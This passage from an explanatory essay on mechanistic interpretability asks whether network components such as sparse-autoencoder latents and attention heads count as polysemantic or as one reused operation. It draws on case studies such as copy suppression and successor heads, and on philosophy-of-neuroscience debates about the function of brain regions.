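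The score based on shared latents and the MonoSemanticity score generally agree, but they can rank individual latents differently. Their correlation across latents was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 autoencoders trained on DINOv3, but as low as 0.22 in some trained on CLIP. One DINOv3 latent fired on a mixture of islands and musical instruments, and another on a wider mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. The score based on shared latents was higher for the first, at 0.12 against 0.05. The MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3 for both and slightly higher for the second. Most people would probably call both latents polysemantic, so the disagreement is about degree.

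To test whether the scores matter in practice, Filus and Pokuciński removed the latents most relevant to a class of images and measured how much a classifier's accuracy on that class fell. When they removed a single latent, accuracy fell more for dictionaries with higher average scores. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 across the two scores and three networks. For CLIP, the correlation disappeared when they removed 16 or 32 latents. Having few active latents could by itself produce much of this relationship. It tends to concentrate a class in fewer latents, so removing one lowers accuracy more, and it also raises the minimum of the score based on shared latents.

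### Dictionaries with random parts

A dictionary could score well, whatever reference the score uses, for reasons that have little to do with finding the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by freezing either the dictionary directions or the encoder weights at their random starting values and training the rest of the autoencoder.

They compared the best frozen version of two designs with fully trained autoencoders of the same design. The table gives the amount by which the frozen version fell short:

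| Measure | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Detecting a labelled concept with one latent | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| Detecting a labelled concept with five latents | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Causal editing | 2.7% | 1.1% |

Training both the encoder and decoder clearly improved reconstruction, but made much less difference to the measures that researchers use as evidence of meaningful latents. A frozen BatchTopK autoencoder with random directions detected labelled concepts with about 71 per cent accuracy using one latent per concept.

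Selection helps explain how autoencoders with frozen random directions can do well on this test. The test selects the latent that best separates inputs with a concept from inputs without it, and among the thousands of latents in a dictionary, some will be related to the concept by chance. The encoder is also still trained, so it can learn to fire on useful groups of inputs even though the directions are frozen.

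The control therefore shows that the learned directions contribute little to a good score for detecting labelled concepts, but not that trained latents are meaningless. A trained dictionary's score on such a test is hard to interpret without the score of a frozen dictionary of the same size and L0.

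## Case studies: a polysemantic component or one reused operation

Researchers compute scores like these for thousands of units at once. They can instead study one component closely to check whether its apparently unrelated jobs are a single operation that the network uses in several tasks. If so, this is component reuse, and the component looked polysemantic only because the feature list was too fine-grained.

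Philosophers of neuroscience ask a similar question about parts of the brain. In *Neural Reuse and the Nature of Evolutionary Constraints*, Rathkopf says a structure is reused only if it contributes to several conceptually distinct tasks. Two tasks are not distinct if one logically entails the other. His example is a travel mug. Using it for coffee on Monday and soup on Tuesday is reuse, but using it for coffee on Monday and hot coffee on Tuesday is not, because carrying hot coffee entails carrying coffee.

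Rathkopf adds that people presumably decide by convention which of a mug's functions are distinct. Carrying coffee doesn't entail carrying soup, but both entail carrying a liquid. Someone who lists "carrying a liquid" as the task will conclude that the mug did the same thing on both days.

The same component can therefore be described in three ways. On a fine-grained list of features, it does several unrelated things and looks polysemantic. If one operation underlies them, the component reuses that operation across several tasks. If those tasks are also counted as one, the component has a single task and there is no reuse. A sufficiently vague description can cover almost anything, so an abstract description needs evidence that the component really works that way.

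### A head that suppresses repeated words

At each position in a text, an attention head takes information selectively from earlier words. That information determines what the head adds to the network's activations, which can raise or lower the scores of possible next words.

Researchers studying narrow tasks found heads in language models that lowered the score of the right answer. In sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, these heads lowered the score of the correct name. In a repeated sequence of random words, they lowered the score of the word that came next the first time. The tasks look quite different, so researchers called the heads "negative name movers" in the first task and "anti-induction heads" in the second.

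*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) proposed one description for both behaviours. It studied L10H7, an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering its score makes "war" more likely. In the two narrow tasks, the repeated word is correct, so the same operation makes the prediction worse.

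Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights, which don't depend on a choice of task. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change the model's output scores if it attended to each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this would happen by chance about 0.02 per cent of the time. They also calculated which token the head would attend to when the model was predicting a given token. For 95.7 per cent of tokens, it was that same token.

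They then tested how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary web text this description covers. They replaced the head with a restricted version that can only suppress copying. It reads only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model considers most likely to come next, and it can only lower the scores of those tokens. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions, $D_{\text{restricted}}$, with the change when they replaced the head's direct contribution with its average, $D_{\text{removed}}$:

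$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

The result was 76.9 per cent. Where removing the head mattered most, it was 88.1 per cent.

The remaining 23 per cent could come from a second function or from copy suppression that the restricted version captures too crudely. For instance, if the head also suppressed "loving" whenever the model predicted "love", the restricted version would miss that effect. L10H7 is monosemantic if one feature only has to account for most of a unit's effect, but the question is still open if no exceptions are allowed. McDougall and colleagues also don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

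The anti-induction behaviour provides a separate check, because random words have little in common with sentences about Mary and John. Across several models, heads that suppressed the correct name more strongly also tended to suppress repeated random words more strongly. L10H7 scored highest on both in GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues conclude that a component can seem to use a task-specific algorithm when it uses a more general one.

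### Heads that find the next item

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports a case that is harder to classify. It found attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2". Such a head looks polysemantic if days, months and numbers are counted separately, but it can also be described more abstractly as performing one operation, moving to the next item in an ordered sequence.

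Gould and colleagues tested each head on eight kinds of sequence, including days, months, numbers and letters. They passed each token through the early part of the network and the head's output weights, then checked whether the correct next item scored higher than every other item of its kind. They called a head a successor head if it passed this test for more than half the tokens, and found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Another 2023 study, *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, reports a head that scores 90.6 per cent on number words, compared with about 3 per cent for the average head.

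A head could score highly by storing a table with a separate entry for each day and each month, rather than by following one rule. Every head applies the same weights to every input, but a single weight matrix can still store unrelated pairs, such as Monday–Tuesday and France–Paris, if the inputs lie along sufficiently different directions.

Gould and colleagues looked for a shared rule in the inputs of one successor head, L12H0 in the language model Pythia-1.4B. They learned to split each token's vector into one part for its position in a sequence and another for the sequence itself. Combining the position part of "February" with the sequence part of "Monday" should then give a vector for "Tuesday". On held-out pairs, the combined vectors always decoded to the right token.

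The method also worked on Roman numerals, which Gould and colleagues had not used to learn the split, except for I, V and X, which are also letters of the alphabet. This is good evidence that the model represents positions in a shared way. It is weaker evidence about the head itself, because the head did not always produce the next item when they passed the combined vectors through it.

A second experiment tested the head more directly. A sparse autoencoder had found ten directions that roughly correspond to the last digit of a number, so "2", "32" and "February" share one. Gould and colleagues took the vector for "fifth", subtracted some of the direction for 5 and added some of the direction for 7. The head then scored "eighth" highest among the ordinal words, as the abstract description predicts.

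When the new digit was larger than the original, such edits worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. They failed for days and letters. The evidence for a shared operation is therefore strongest for numbers, and the head may handle days and letters partly in other ways.

Even if all eight sequences use one operation, the head also does other things. Gould and colleagues sampled ordinary text and looked at where the head helped the model predict the next token. Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the head's reduction in loss. In other cases, the head helped complete acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager", copy an earlier token, or predict a later item that wasn't the next one.

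That last behaviour may not be a separate job. The head's weights generally favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones, so it can raise "third" after "first" as a side effect of raising "second". Acronyms are harder to fit under the same description. A broader one, such as "continues a conventional pattern", doesn't specify what the head will predict, and the experiments don't show that it computes acronyms and successors in the same way. Gould and colleagues call the head polysemantic for this reason.

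The verdict on L12H0 depends on which of these jobs appear on the list and how finely it divides them:

| Feature list | Entries the head responds to |
|---|---|
| "next day", "next month", "next number" | Three |
| "next item in a sequence" | One |
| "next item in a sequence", "acronym" | Two |

The head counts as monosemantic under the middle list partly because that list leaves out acronyms. A researcher who tested the head only on sequences would never notice the omission. This error is easy to make when researchers choose a set of tasks, find the heads that matter for them and name the heads after the tasks, a common practice that *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises.

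Tasks that share a head can also differ in the other components they use. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* reports that a circuit (a group of components that work together) identified using sequences of months scored 80.3 per cent on months, but only 43.7 per cent on numerals and 32.4 per cent on number words.

### The same sum in different texts

Swapping one component for another provides stronger evidence in a case from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the outputs of the network's neuron layers instead of reconstructing their activations. The transcoder's latents can therefore stand in for steps of the computation.

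On the problem 36 + 59, some latents represented the approximate size of the sum, while others computed its last digit. One of the last-digit latents responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

The same latent also fires on texts that look nothing like arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical measurements, it fires just before an observation's end time. The observation began at minute 6 and the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts minute 45. In a bibliography, it fires before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 36 + 1959 = 1995.

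This latent would count as polysemantic if we described it by the topics it activates on, since astronomy and polymer chemistry have little in common, but as monosemantic if we described it by the calculations it activates on. To test the second description, the Anthropic researchers suppressed the latent in the bibliography and activated another one for adding two numbers that end in 9. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model computes the year by addition.

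Interventions on 36 + 59 gave a similar but less consistent result. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the contribution of latents for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Reversing the latents for numbers ending in 9 should then give 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. They warn against overinterpreting such results.

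The model can also use the result of an addition for different purposes. When it evaluates (4 + 5) × 3, latents for 4 + 5 help it reach 27, but on simpler problems they make it more likely to answer 9. These latents have two effects on the answer but compute only one sum, so whether someone counts one function or two depends on which they list.

One might ask why the network doesn't have a single latent for all sums that end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a latent of this kind cannot compute such a property in one step. Before its threshold, the latent's activation is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second and a constant, so

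$$p(6,9) + p(7,8) = p(6,8) + p(7,9)$$

If the latent is above its threshold on both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, the left side exceeds twice the threshold, so at least one term on the right must exceed the threshold. The latent therefore also fires on 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. The model needs an intermediate step with narrower latents. In this case, the way networks and transcoders combine inputs explains part of the fine granularity, so the sparsity penalty and a person's choice of concepts need not explain all of it.

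By comparison, the evidence for a single description of the cat-and-car neuron consists of images that do or don't activate it. A shared V shape would be a common trigger, but the examples don't include an intervention like the one used on publication years to show a common operation.

### Dividing one neuron into several

Researchers can also do the opposite and split one apparently shared unit into several. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) divides a neuron according to the earlier neurons that activate it. The researchers assume that each meaning of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit and that these circuits happen to meet at the same neuron.

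For each of the 100 images that most activate neuron $k$, they calculate how much each neuron $i$ in the layer below contributes:

$$R_i = A_i \, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here $A_i$ is the activation of the lower neuron, and the derivative measures how strongly a small change in $A_i$ would affect neuron $k$. A clustering algorithm then sorts the images into groups with similar contributions, and each group becomes a "virtual" neuron. The method assigns a new image to the virtual neuron whose typical contributions are closest to the image's own.

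In networks trained to classify photographs, this method split one neuron into a virtual neuron for hairy dogs and another for mazes. It also split the neuron in ResNet50 that fires on lipstick and wild boars. The contributions separated meanings better than the activations of the whole layer, because a layer also responds to irrelevant parts of an image. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its images also contained boats or aeroplanes, which changed the layer's activations but had little to do with why that neuron fired.

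The method alone can't establish whether a neuron is polysemantic. The experimenter chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm produces two groups even from a neuron that responds only to lines. Dreyer and colleagues therefore measured how far apart the groups' images were in CLIP's embedding space. Some groups were very different, as with lipstick and boars, while others were more closely related. This comparison depends on CLIP's measure of image similarity, and Dreyer and colleagues recommend further tests with human judges.

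Different incoming circuits also don't imply different meanings. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(A_1 + A_2)$, where $A_1$ detects dogs that face left and $A_2$ detects dogs that face right. The contributions might be (5, 0) for one image and (0, 5) for another, and the method would divide the neuron in two. It would get the same numbers if $A_1$ detected dogs and $A_2$ detected mazes. The method can identify two sources of input, but someone still has to decide whether they detect versions of one thing.

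The latent that adds 6 and 9 might be divided in a similar way. In the bibliography, some of its input comes from latents for the journal's founding year, which a plain arithmetic problem doesn't need. Grouping its inputs by source could separate bibliographies from arithmetic, even though the latent contributes the same calculation to both.

### Splitting that looks like degeneracy

Dividing units too finely can also make several of them seem to perform the same function. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but each latent was active on only some. Latents became less general as the transcoder grew.

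A search for the units that make the model predict "during" will therefore find many. The network might have only one direction for predicting "during", which the transcoder has divided among several latents, so the apparent degeneracy could come from the transcoder. The ten or more latents for name order in GPT-2 could have arisen in the same way.

Suppose three latents divide the twelve prompts equally, with only one active on each prompt, so none can stand in for another. Deleting one affects four prompts and leaves the other eight unchanged. On average the model loses only a third of the effect, which could make each latent look like a backup for the others.

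An experimenter can distinguish the two by deleting one unit and checking whether another compensates on the same input. Latents in the same layer cannot compensate for one another, because the transcoder computes them all from the same activations before the deletion has any effect. Another sign of splitting is that the number of units with the same function changes with dictionary size, although the network stays the same.

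Several latents may also be active at once and have the same effect. In a prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents responded to the word "Digital". Each responded more strongly to different contexts or capitalisation, but all three influenced the same later latents, because completing the acronym depended on the word starting with D. Ameisen and colleagues grouped the three by hand into a "supernode" and treated it as one unit.

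They found no automatic method that could produce all the groups they needed, because the right group depends on the prompt. For example, if the task were to preserve capitalisation, the difference between the three latents could matter, and grouping them would hide it.

Attention heads show compensation more clearly, though it can mislead there too. In the sentences about Mary and John, three heads in GPT-2 Small copy the correct name. When McDougall and colleagues removed these heads' output, later heads made up for part of the loss. L10H7 and another copy-suppressing head accounted for 39 per cent of this recovery.

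Once the model predicted the name less strongly, those two heads had less to suppress, so they lowered its score less. They hadn't taken over the missing heads' function. Other heads did begin to copy the name, and these are a better example of degeneracy. Measuring only how far the correct name's score recovered would put both groups under the same label.

Real redundancy can also conceal reuse. If component A helps with two tasks but component B can take over one of them, removing A will harm only the other task, and A will look specialised. The same problem arises in neuroscience, where some researchers infer separate brain modules from cases in which one ability fails and another survives. Zerilli argues in *Neural redundancy and its relation to neural reuse* that redundancy explains such cases better.

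### Testing for a shared operation

Removing a component is a poor way to tell whether it is polysemantic or performs one reused operation. If removing an attention head harms both translation and arithmetic, the head matters for both tasks, but it could be performing a different operation for each or one operation that both use. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes this point about attention heads, citing one in a small language model that has several functions depending on context.

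Looking at where a head attends isn't enough either. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in the language model Mistral-7B into twelve operations, such as reading the previous token or reading tokens 17 to 64 places back. Excluding the positions where heads put surplus attention, the median head's most common operation took up less than a quarter of its attention.

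Most heads look like mixtures of the operations on this list. A head that did only copy suppression would too, because it would attend to a predicted word wherever that word last appeared, and its attention would fall under several of the operations.

Swapping activations between contexts is more informative. If a head uses one rule to move both days and months forward, inserting the part of a month's representation that encodes its position into the representation of a day should change the output predictably. If the head uses separate rules, the output should be wrong or unrelated. A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the inserted vector may lack something else the head needs.

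This test reveals little about a single neuron, which outputs one number through fixed weights. If the cat-and-car neuron has an activation of 5 for both a cat and a car, exchanging the two values changes nothing, whether the neuron has one meaning or two. An experimenter has to examine how the neuron's inputs produce that value, or how later layers combine it with other information. By contrast, an attention head adds a vector, which can differ between contexts even when the head is equally active in both.

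Some interventions reveal both a shared part and a specific part. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied heads that contribute to contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. Searches based on different relations between words returned different sets of heads. Yet the sets repeatedly shared a general component that transferred between families of relations, though its effect varied with the relation's family and subtype. This result falls between one reused operation and a separate operation for each relation.

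An intervention can also help with several tasks without revealing what they share. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found heads whose modification improved translation across different languages and linguistic problems. The paper suggests that these heads add a common component to the model's activations, but leaves the question for future work. Until someone isolates such a component, it is unclear whether the heads have one general function or several.

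A good abstract description should also predict what a component will do in contexts that weren't used to find the description. Copy suppression does this well because it specifies which word's score should fall. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes a looser description for head L5H2. The head's output favours "minimum" and "whopping" in a passage about $1,000 tickets, "whatsoever" after "little, if any", and "authorised" in a passage about rules for transfers. The paper tentatively describes all of these as completions that involve quantity or degree.

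That description may be right, but it would be hard to predict "authorised" from it. A fair test would give some people the single description and others a list of separate ones, then ask them all to predict the head's output on new passages. If the single description did as well as the list, there would be good reason to prefer it. If it did worse, the difference would show how much information it had lost.

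Even this test doesn't settle which level of abstraction to use. A general description might predict slightly less than a list of twenty specific ones but be much shorter, and researchers can reasonably disagree about which is better. Rathkopf describes a similar choice for the brain. If a structure's function is something as abstract as gain modulation (multiplying incoming signals), then every apparently new activity is the same function in a new context. Otherwise, the best description may be an open-ended list of what the structure does in each context.

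## Arguments over whether one feature set is correct

Philosophers of neuroscience have argued since at least 2005 about whether a brain region has one general function or many specific ones, and they have responded directly to one another's examples.

### Brain regions with many functions

In 2000, Cohen and colleagues used brain scans to study the left posterior lateral fusiform, a region on the underside of the left hemisphere. It was more active when people looked at words than when they looked at checkerboards, so they took its function to be identifying written words. But Price and Friston (2005) pointed out that the region is also active when people name pictures or patches of colour, or tell braille words from non-words.

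Klein (2012), in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, notes that researchers often treat activity in a brain region as a sign that someone is using a particular ability. This inference works only if the region is rarely active otherwise. Suppose a region is active in 90 per cent of reading tasks and half of all other tasks, and one task in ten involves reading. As a detector of reading, the region has a recall of 90 per cent but a precision of 17 per cent, because only one in six of the tasks that activate it involves reading.

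Price and Friston thought the problem was the list of functions. Every task that activates this region seems to require people to combine perception with movement, so Price and Friston described the region as having a single function, "sensorimotor integration". They hoped that labels this general would let researchers predict function from activity and activity from function. They also wanted to drop specific labels such as "identifies written words", because reading depends on interactions among several regions.

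Klein illustrates their idea with a computer routine for the fast Fourier transform, which converts a signal into its component frequencies. An image program uses the routine to find fine detail it can discard, and an audio program uses it to separate channels. The routine has two functions if we describe what each program uses it for, but one if we describe the conversion.

Klein replies that a description general enough to cover every case may be uninformative. At some level of abstraction, nearly all of the cortex integrates perception and movement, so the label can't explain why reading activates this region instead of another. It's also hard to think of a theory of reading that the label would rule out.

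Defending "sensorimotor integration" as a placeholder assumes that researchers can find a more precise general description. Klein doubts that one always exists, and gives the pistons of a diesel truck as an example. Pistons normally turn burning fuel into motion, but when the driver uses the engine brake, they compress air and slow the truck down. Each description is useful, but one that covers both, such as "speeds the truck up, slows it down or keeps its speed steady", also fits everything else under the bonnet.

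Facchin and Viola, in *Structure and function in the predictive brain*, examine the extreme case of predictive processing, the theory that the whole brain works by reducing the errors in its own predictions. Taken at face value, the theory gives every region the same function. Facchin and Viola object that a neurologist can't use such a label to predict which abilities an injury will impair, and that it doesn't explain why regions differ in structure.

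They also describe a more successful generalisation. The fusiform face area responds strongly to faces, but in experts it also responds to chess games or radiological images. Some researchers therefore relabelled its function from "face recognition" to "expertise-based recognition". The new label is broader but still leads to testable predictions, for instance that the region will respond more to a chess position in a master than in a beginner.

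A general description is therefore useful as long as some observation could count against it. Copy suppression meets this condition, but "helps to predict the next word" doesn't, since it applies to nearly every part of a language model.

### Functions that depend on context

Klein proposes keeping the specific functions and attaching each one to a context. If a region identifies words in context C, and a new task within C activates the region, we can infer that the region is identifying words there too. We can't infer this for a task outside C. Klein uses "context" to mean the network of other regions working at the same time, although experimenters usually have to use the task as a stand-in.

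This means we also need a list of contexts, and people disagree about that too. Kanwisher and colleagues found that the fusiform face area was more active when people looked at faces than at houses, and took this as support for a specialised face module. Ishai and colleagues made the same comparison but assumed that recognising faces and recognising houses were two versions of one process, so they interpreted the difference in activity as evidence about how that process works.

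Klein argues that data can test such assumptions. Lenartowicz and colleagues (2010) collected published scans for four supposed components of self-control: choosing a response, inhibiting a response, switching tasks and holding information in memory. They tested whether a classifier could use patterns of activity across the brain to distinguish the components. It did much worse with task switching, which is some reason to remove it from the list. The patterns for the other three overlapped, although the classifier could separate them, so none of the components had a brain region to itself.

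In *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function*, Burnston (2016) also rejects what he calls absolutism, the view that each part of the brain should have a single function. He argues specifically against the version that describes this function as a computation.

McCaffrey (2015), in *The Brain's Heterogeneous Functional Landscape*, argues that neither Price and Friston's account nor Klein's works for every region. He thinks that brain areas, like genes and organs, have several functions in different ways, and that researchers need different strategies for different cases. Hensel (2015), in *Poetic justice*, lists the possibilities that McCaffrey discusses, and each has a counterpart in neural networks:

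- A region may contain subregions that each do one thing. One study that McCaffrey cites reported clusters in the fusiform face area that were selective for things other than faces. Similarly, a neuron may look polysemantic because several directions, each with one meaning, overlap on it.
- A region may do the same thing in several networks, as the copy-suppressing head does in several tasks.
- A region may do different things in different networks. The head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and also completes acronyms may be a case of this.

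If McCaffrey is right, it would be a mistake to use only general or only specific descriptions for all units. An investigator would have to find out which kind suits each unit before choosing a feature list.

Hensel argues that Price and Friston's view doesn't really conflict with Klein's, and that the two only seem to conflict because of misreadings. Klein does accept that a general description and a specific one can both be true of the same region. The two sides still disagree about which descriptions are worth using, and especially about whether to abandon the specific ones.

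### One latent for dogs or eight for breeds

Similar positions exist for neural networks, and an example helps compare them. Suppose a narrow dictionary has a latent that fires on dogs of every breed. A wider dictionary for the same layer has eight latents, each for a different breed, and no general dog latent.

For simplicity, this example treats any two entries on a feature list as unrelated. The dog latent is monosemantic if the list has an entry for "dog", and polysemantic if it has the eight breeds instead. The two sides can disagree about which list to use even if they agree about every activation.

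### The view that networks have true features

Many researchers write as if a trained network has one correct list of features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, quote a survey that describes the goal of much interpretability work as finding the "ground truth network features". Sharkey and colleagues similarly write of carving networks at their joints.

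On this view, the dog latent is either monosemantic or polysemantic, even if nobody knows which yet. If the network represents dogs as a single category, the latent is monosemantic and the eight breed latents are a product of the wider autoencoder. If the network represents only the breeds, the dog latent blends eight features and is polysemantic.

Dictionaries of different sizes haven't converged on one list of features, which seems to count against the view that one list is correct. A defender can answer that the autoencoders are at fault. They often fail to recover features that an experimenter planted, even though a correct list exists in those experiments. The training loss can also be lower when an autoencoder splits a single feature of the network into several. The lack of convergence is therefore weak evidence that no correct list exists.

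The answer works, but it also weakens the case for true features. If autoencoders would split latents whether or not the network had a correct list of features, their results can't show that it has one. It would be better evidence if several methods with different built-in biases found the same list, and the features on it also predicted the effects of interventions.

Even if true features exist, listing them may not settle how many meanings a latent has. The network might represent a poodle as a shared "dog" part plus a part specific to poodles. The correct list would then contain "dog" as well as the eight breeds, and the dog latent would respond to nine entries. Someone would still have to decide whether a category and its members count as separate meanings.

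### The view that no decomposition is privileged

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has a unique natural decomposition. They point out that feature splitting looks like a failure only if one expects a single correct list of features.

Their argument draws on how philosophers of science describe mechanisms. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts and activities that produce something. A biologist may treat a neuron's firing as a single activity when explaining a circuit, then explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations are mechanistic, and neither is uniquely correct. Which is more useful depends on what the biologist wants to explain.

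Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, which holds that scientists often need several models of the same thing for different purposes. On this view, the dog latent is monosemantic when explaining how the network tells pets from furniture. It is polysemantic when explaining why the network confuses two breeds, because that explanation needs the longer list.

The comparison with biology is imperfect. Ion channels are parts of a neuron, but a latent for labradors isn't part of the dog latent in the same sense, because labradors are a kind of dog. Levels of mechanism therefore don't by themselves show that both dictionaries are acceptable. The pluralist has a better argument when two lists divide the same inputs differently, such as when one contains colours and shapes separately and the other contains their combinations.

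Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By this standard, pluralism does not permit every list of features. Many lists fail at all three, such as a list of latents for chance patterns in noise.

Pluralists still have to resolve conflicting predictions. Two decompositions may both seem useful but predict different results from the same experiment, in which case at least one prediction is wrong. Pluralists can accept both a dog latent and separate breed latents, but they can't accept both that changing a particular direction affects every breed and that changing it affects only poodles.

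### Choosing a dictionary for the task

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique and complete list of indivisible features exists. They suggest that researchers either look for such a list with other methods or try dictionaries of several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Someone who believes in true features could follow this advice until a better method comes along.

Suppose an engineer wants to make a model forget everything about dogs. The narrow dictionary has one dog latent to switch off, and that latent is monosemantic relative to the topics the engineer cares about. A colleague who wants the model to forget only poodles needs the wider dictionary, because the narrow one has no latent for poodles alone, and its dog latent is polysemantic relative to a list of breeds.

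Leask and colleagues admit that their methods don't identify the right size for a given task. A researcher can compare several sizes on labelled examples, but only if the thing of interest has labels. Unlearning dogs is easy to test this way, but searching a model for dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of is much harder because the researcher doesn't know what to label.

A single task may also have no best dictionary size. A researcher could combine latents from several dictionaries, but would then need a rule for choosing each latent, so the original problem would recur at the level of individual latents.

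### The shortest description

The minimum description length principle, a general rule in statistics for choosing between models, offers a criterion that doesn't mention tasks. It favours whichever model allows the shortest complete description of the data, counting the length of the model itself. For a dictionary, the description has to include:

- the directions in the dictionary;
- which latents are active on each input, and how strongly;
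- the corrections needed to turn the reconstruction into the original activation, to some chosen accuracy.

Unlike the usual training loss, this rule charges for adding latents, so splitting stops when the cost of describing new directions exceeds the savings.

The dog example shows how this works. Suppose that dogs appear in one input in a hundred, the eight breeds are equally common, and a direction consists of 2,304 numbers at 8 bits each. An efficient code uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to name something that occurs with probability $p$, so naming "dog" takes 6.6 bits and naming a breed takes 9.6. Suppose also that corrections take 30 bits per input with the dog latent and 20 with a breed latent. If the cost of recording how strongly the latent fires is the same in both dictionaries, we can leave it out:

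| Cost in bits | One dog latent | Eight breed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | 18,432 | 147,456 |
| Naming and corrections, per dog input | 36.6 | 29.6 |
| Total for 10,000 dog inputs | about 385,000 | about 444,000 |
| Total for 100,000 dog inputs | about 3,683,000 | about 3,112,000 |

The dog latent gives the shorter description for the smaller sample, and the breed latents give the shorter description for the larger one. The two descriptions are the same length at 18,432 dog inputs. By this criterion, the feature list should contain "dog" when there are fewer dog inputs than that, which makes the dog latent monosemantic, and the individual breeds when there are more, which makes it polysemantic.

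It seems odd that a fact about a network should depend on how many inputs someone recorded. The choice between latents also depends on the required accuracy. If the experimenter tolerates errors as large as the differences between breeds, the breed latents don't reduce the corrections needed, and the dog latent is preferred for any amount of data.

A defender can reply that these choices need not be arbitrary. The experimenter could set the accuracy by how much error the network's outputs can tolerate, and use enough data that further examples don't change the result. With enough data, the number of bits needed to describe the directions becomes negligible, and the criterion favors the breed latents whenever they save more than the 3 extra bits needed to name a breed. But with that much data, the criterion also no longer rules out splits that save only a little on each input.

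The rule may be more helpful for deciding which features are related. Suppose we describe the shared dog direction once in full, then describe each breed by its difference from that direction, using 4 bits per number for the differences instead of 8. The directions then take 92,160 bits instead of 147,456. Naming a breed as "dog" and then one of eight breeds still takes 9.6 bits. This gives a reason to treat breeds as related. If lipstick and wild boars have no shared part to describe once, the method gives no reason to group them.

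### Causal role in the network

Another proposal is to divide features by the effects of intervening on the network, which is a stronger test than whether later layers can distinguish the cases.

Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, the thing in the world that it represents. Two people can agree that a certain direction is the vehicle and still disagree about whether its content is "dog" or a list of breeds. Philosophers have not settled what determines the content. It might be the inputs that produce the activation, the behaviour that follows from it, or something else.

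The causal proposal emphasizes the effects of a latent's activation. The dog latent adds the same direction for every breed, varying only in strength. If the strength doesn't depend on the breed, the latent carries information to later layers only about whether a dog is present. It therefore has one content and is monosemantic, even if other directions encode the breed.

An experimenter could test the breed latents on a picture of a labrador by replacing the labrador latent's contribution with the poodle latent's. If the network's answer to "which breed is this?" changes from labrador to poodle, the breeds differ causally. But its answer to "is there an animal in the picture?" probably won't change, so the breeds count as separate features for identifying the breed but as a single feature for detecting an animal.

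A critic could conclude that the causal criterion still requires a choice, because someone has to select the behaviour. Including every possible behaviour wouldn't help, since almost any difference between two inputs would then define a separate feature.

The reply is that researchers state which behaviour they chose, and the network determines the rest. In the first-letter test, for instance, Gemma relied on the "starts with S" part of "short", regardless of what a person might have preferred. Williams and colleagues also mention causal abstraction, a formal framework in which high-level and low-level descriptions of the same network can serve different goals. Both "dog" and "poodle" could appear in causally accurate accounts.

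If the dog latent's direction includes some of the labrador direction, turning up the latent will push the network's output towards labradors, and the experimenter might attribute this bias to the network when it comes from the dictionary.

### Subspaces instead of directions

Some findings suggest treating a stable subspace, meaning a set of directions and all their linear combinations, as the unit instead of a single direction. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds sometimes learn different latents that occupy much the same part of the activation space, and groups of latents can describe curved features better than individual latents can.

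In the dog example, the eight breed directions span a subspace of at most eight dimensions. Another run might divide the dogs by size and coat instead of breed and still use the same subspace. If we treat the subspace as the unit, and it is active only on dogs, it is monosemantic on a list that contains "dog". An input's position in the subspace can then indicate the breed, so each breed doesn't need its own unit.

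Stability alone can't pick out this subspace, though. The whole activation space is the same in every run, but it is useless as a unit because it contains everything. A larger subspace that covers both dogs and cats may also be as stable as the one for dogs. The choice between "dog" and "animal" therefore remains, but it is now a choice between a smaller subspace and a larger one.

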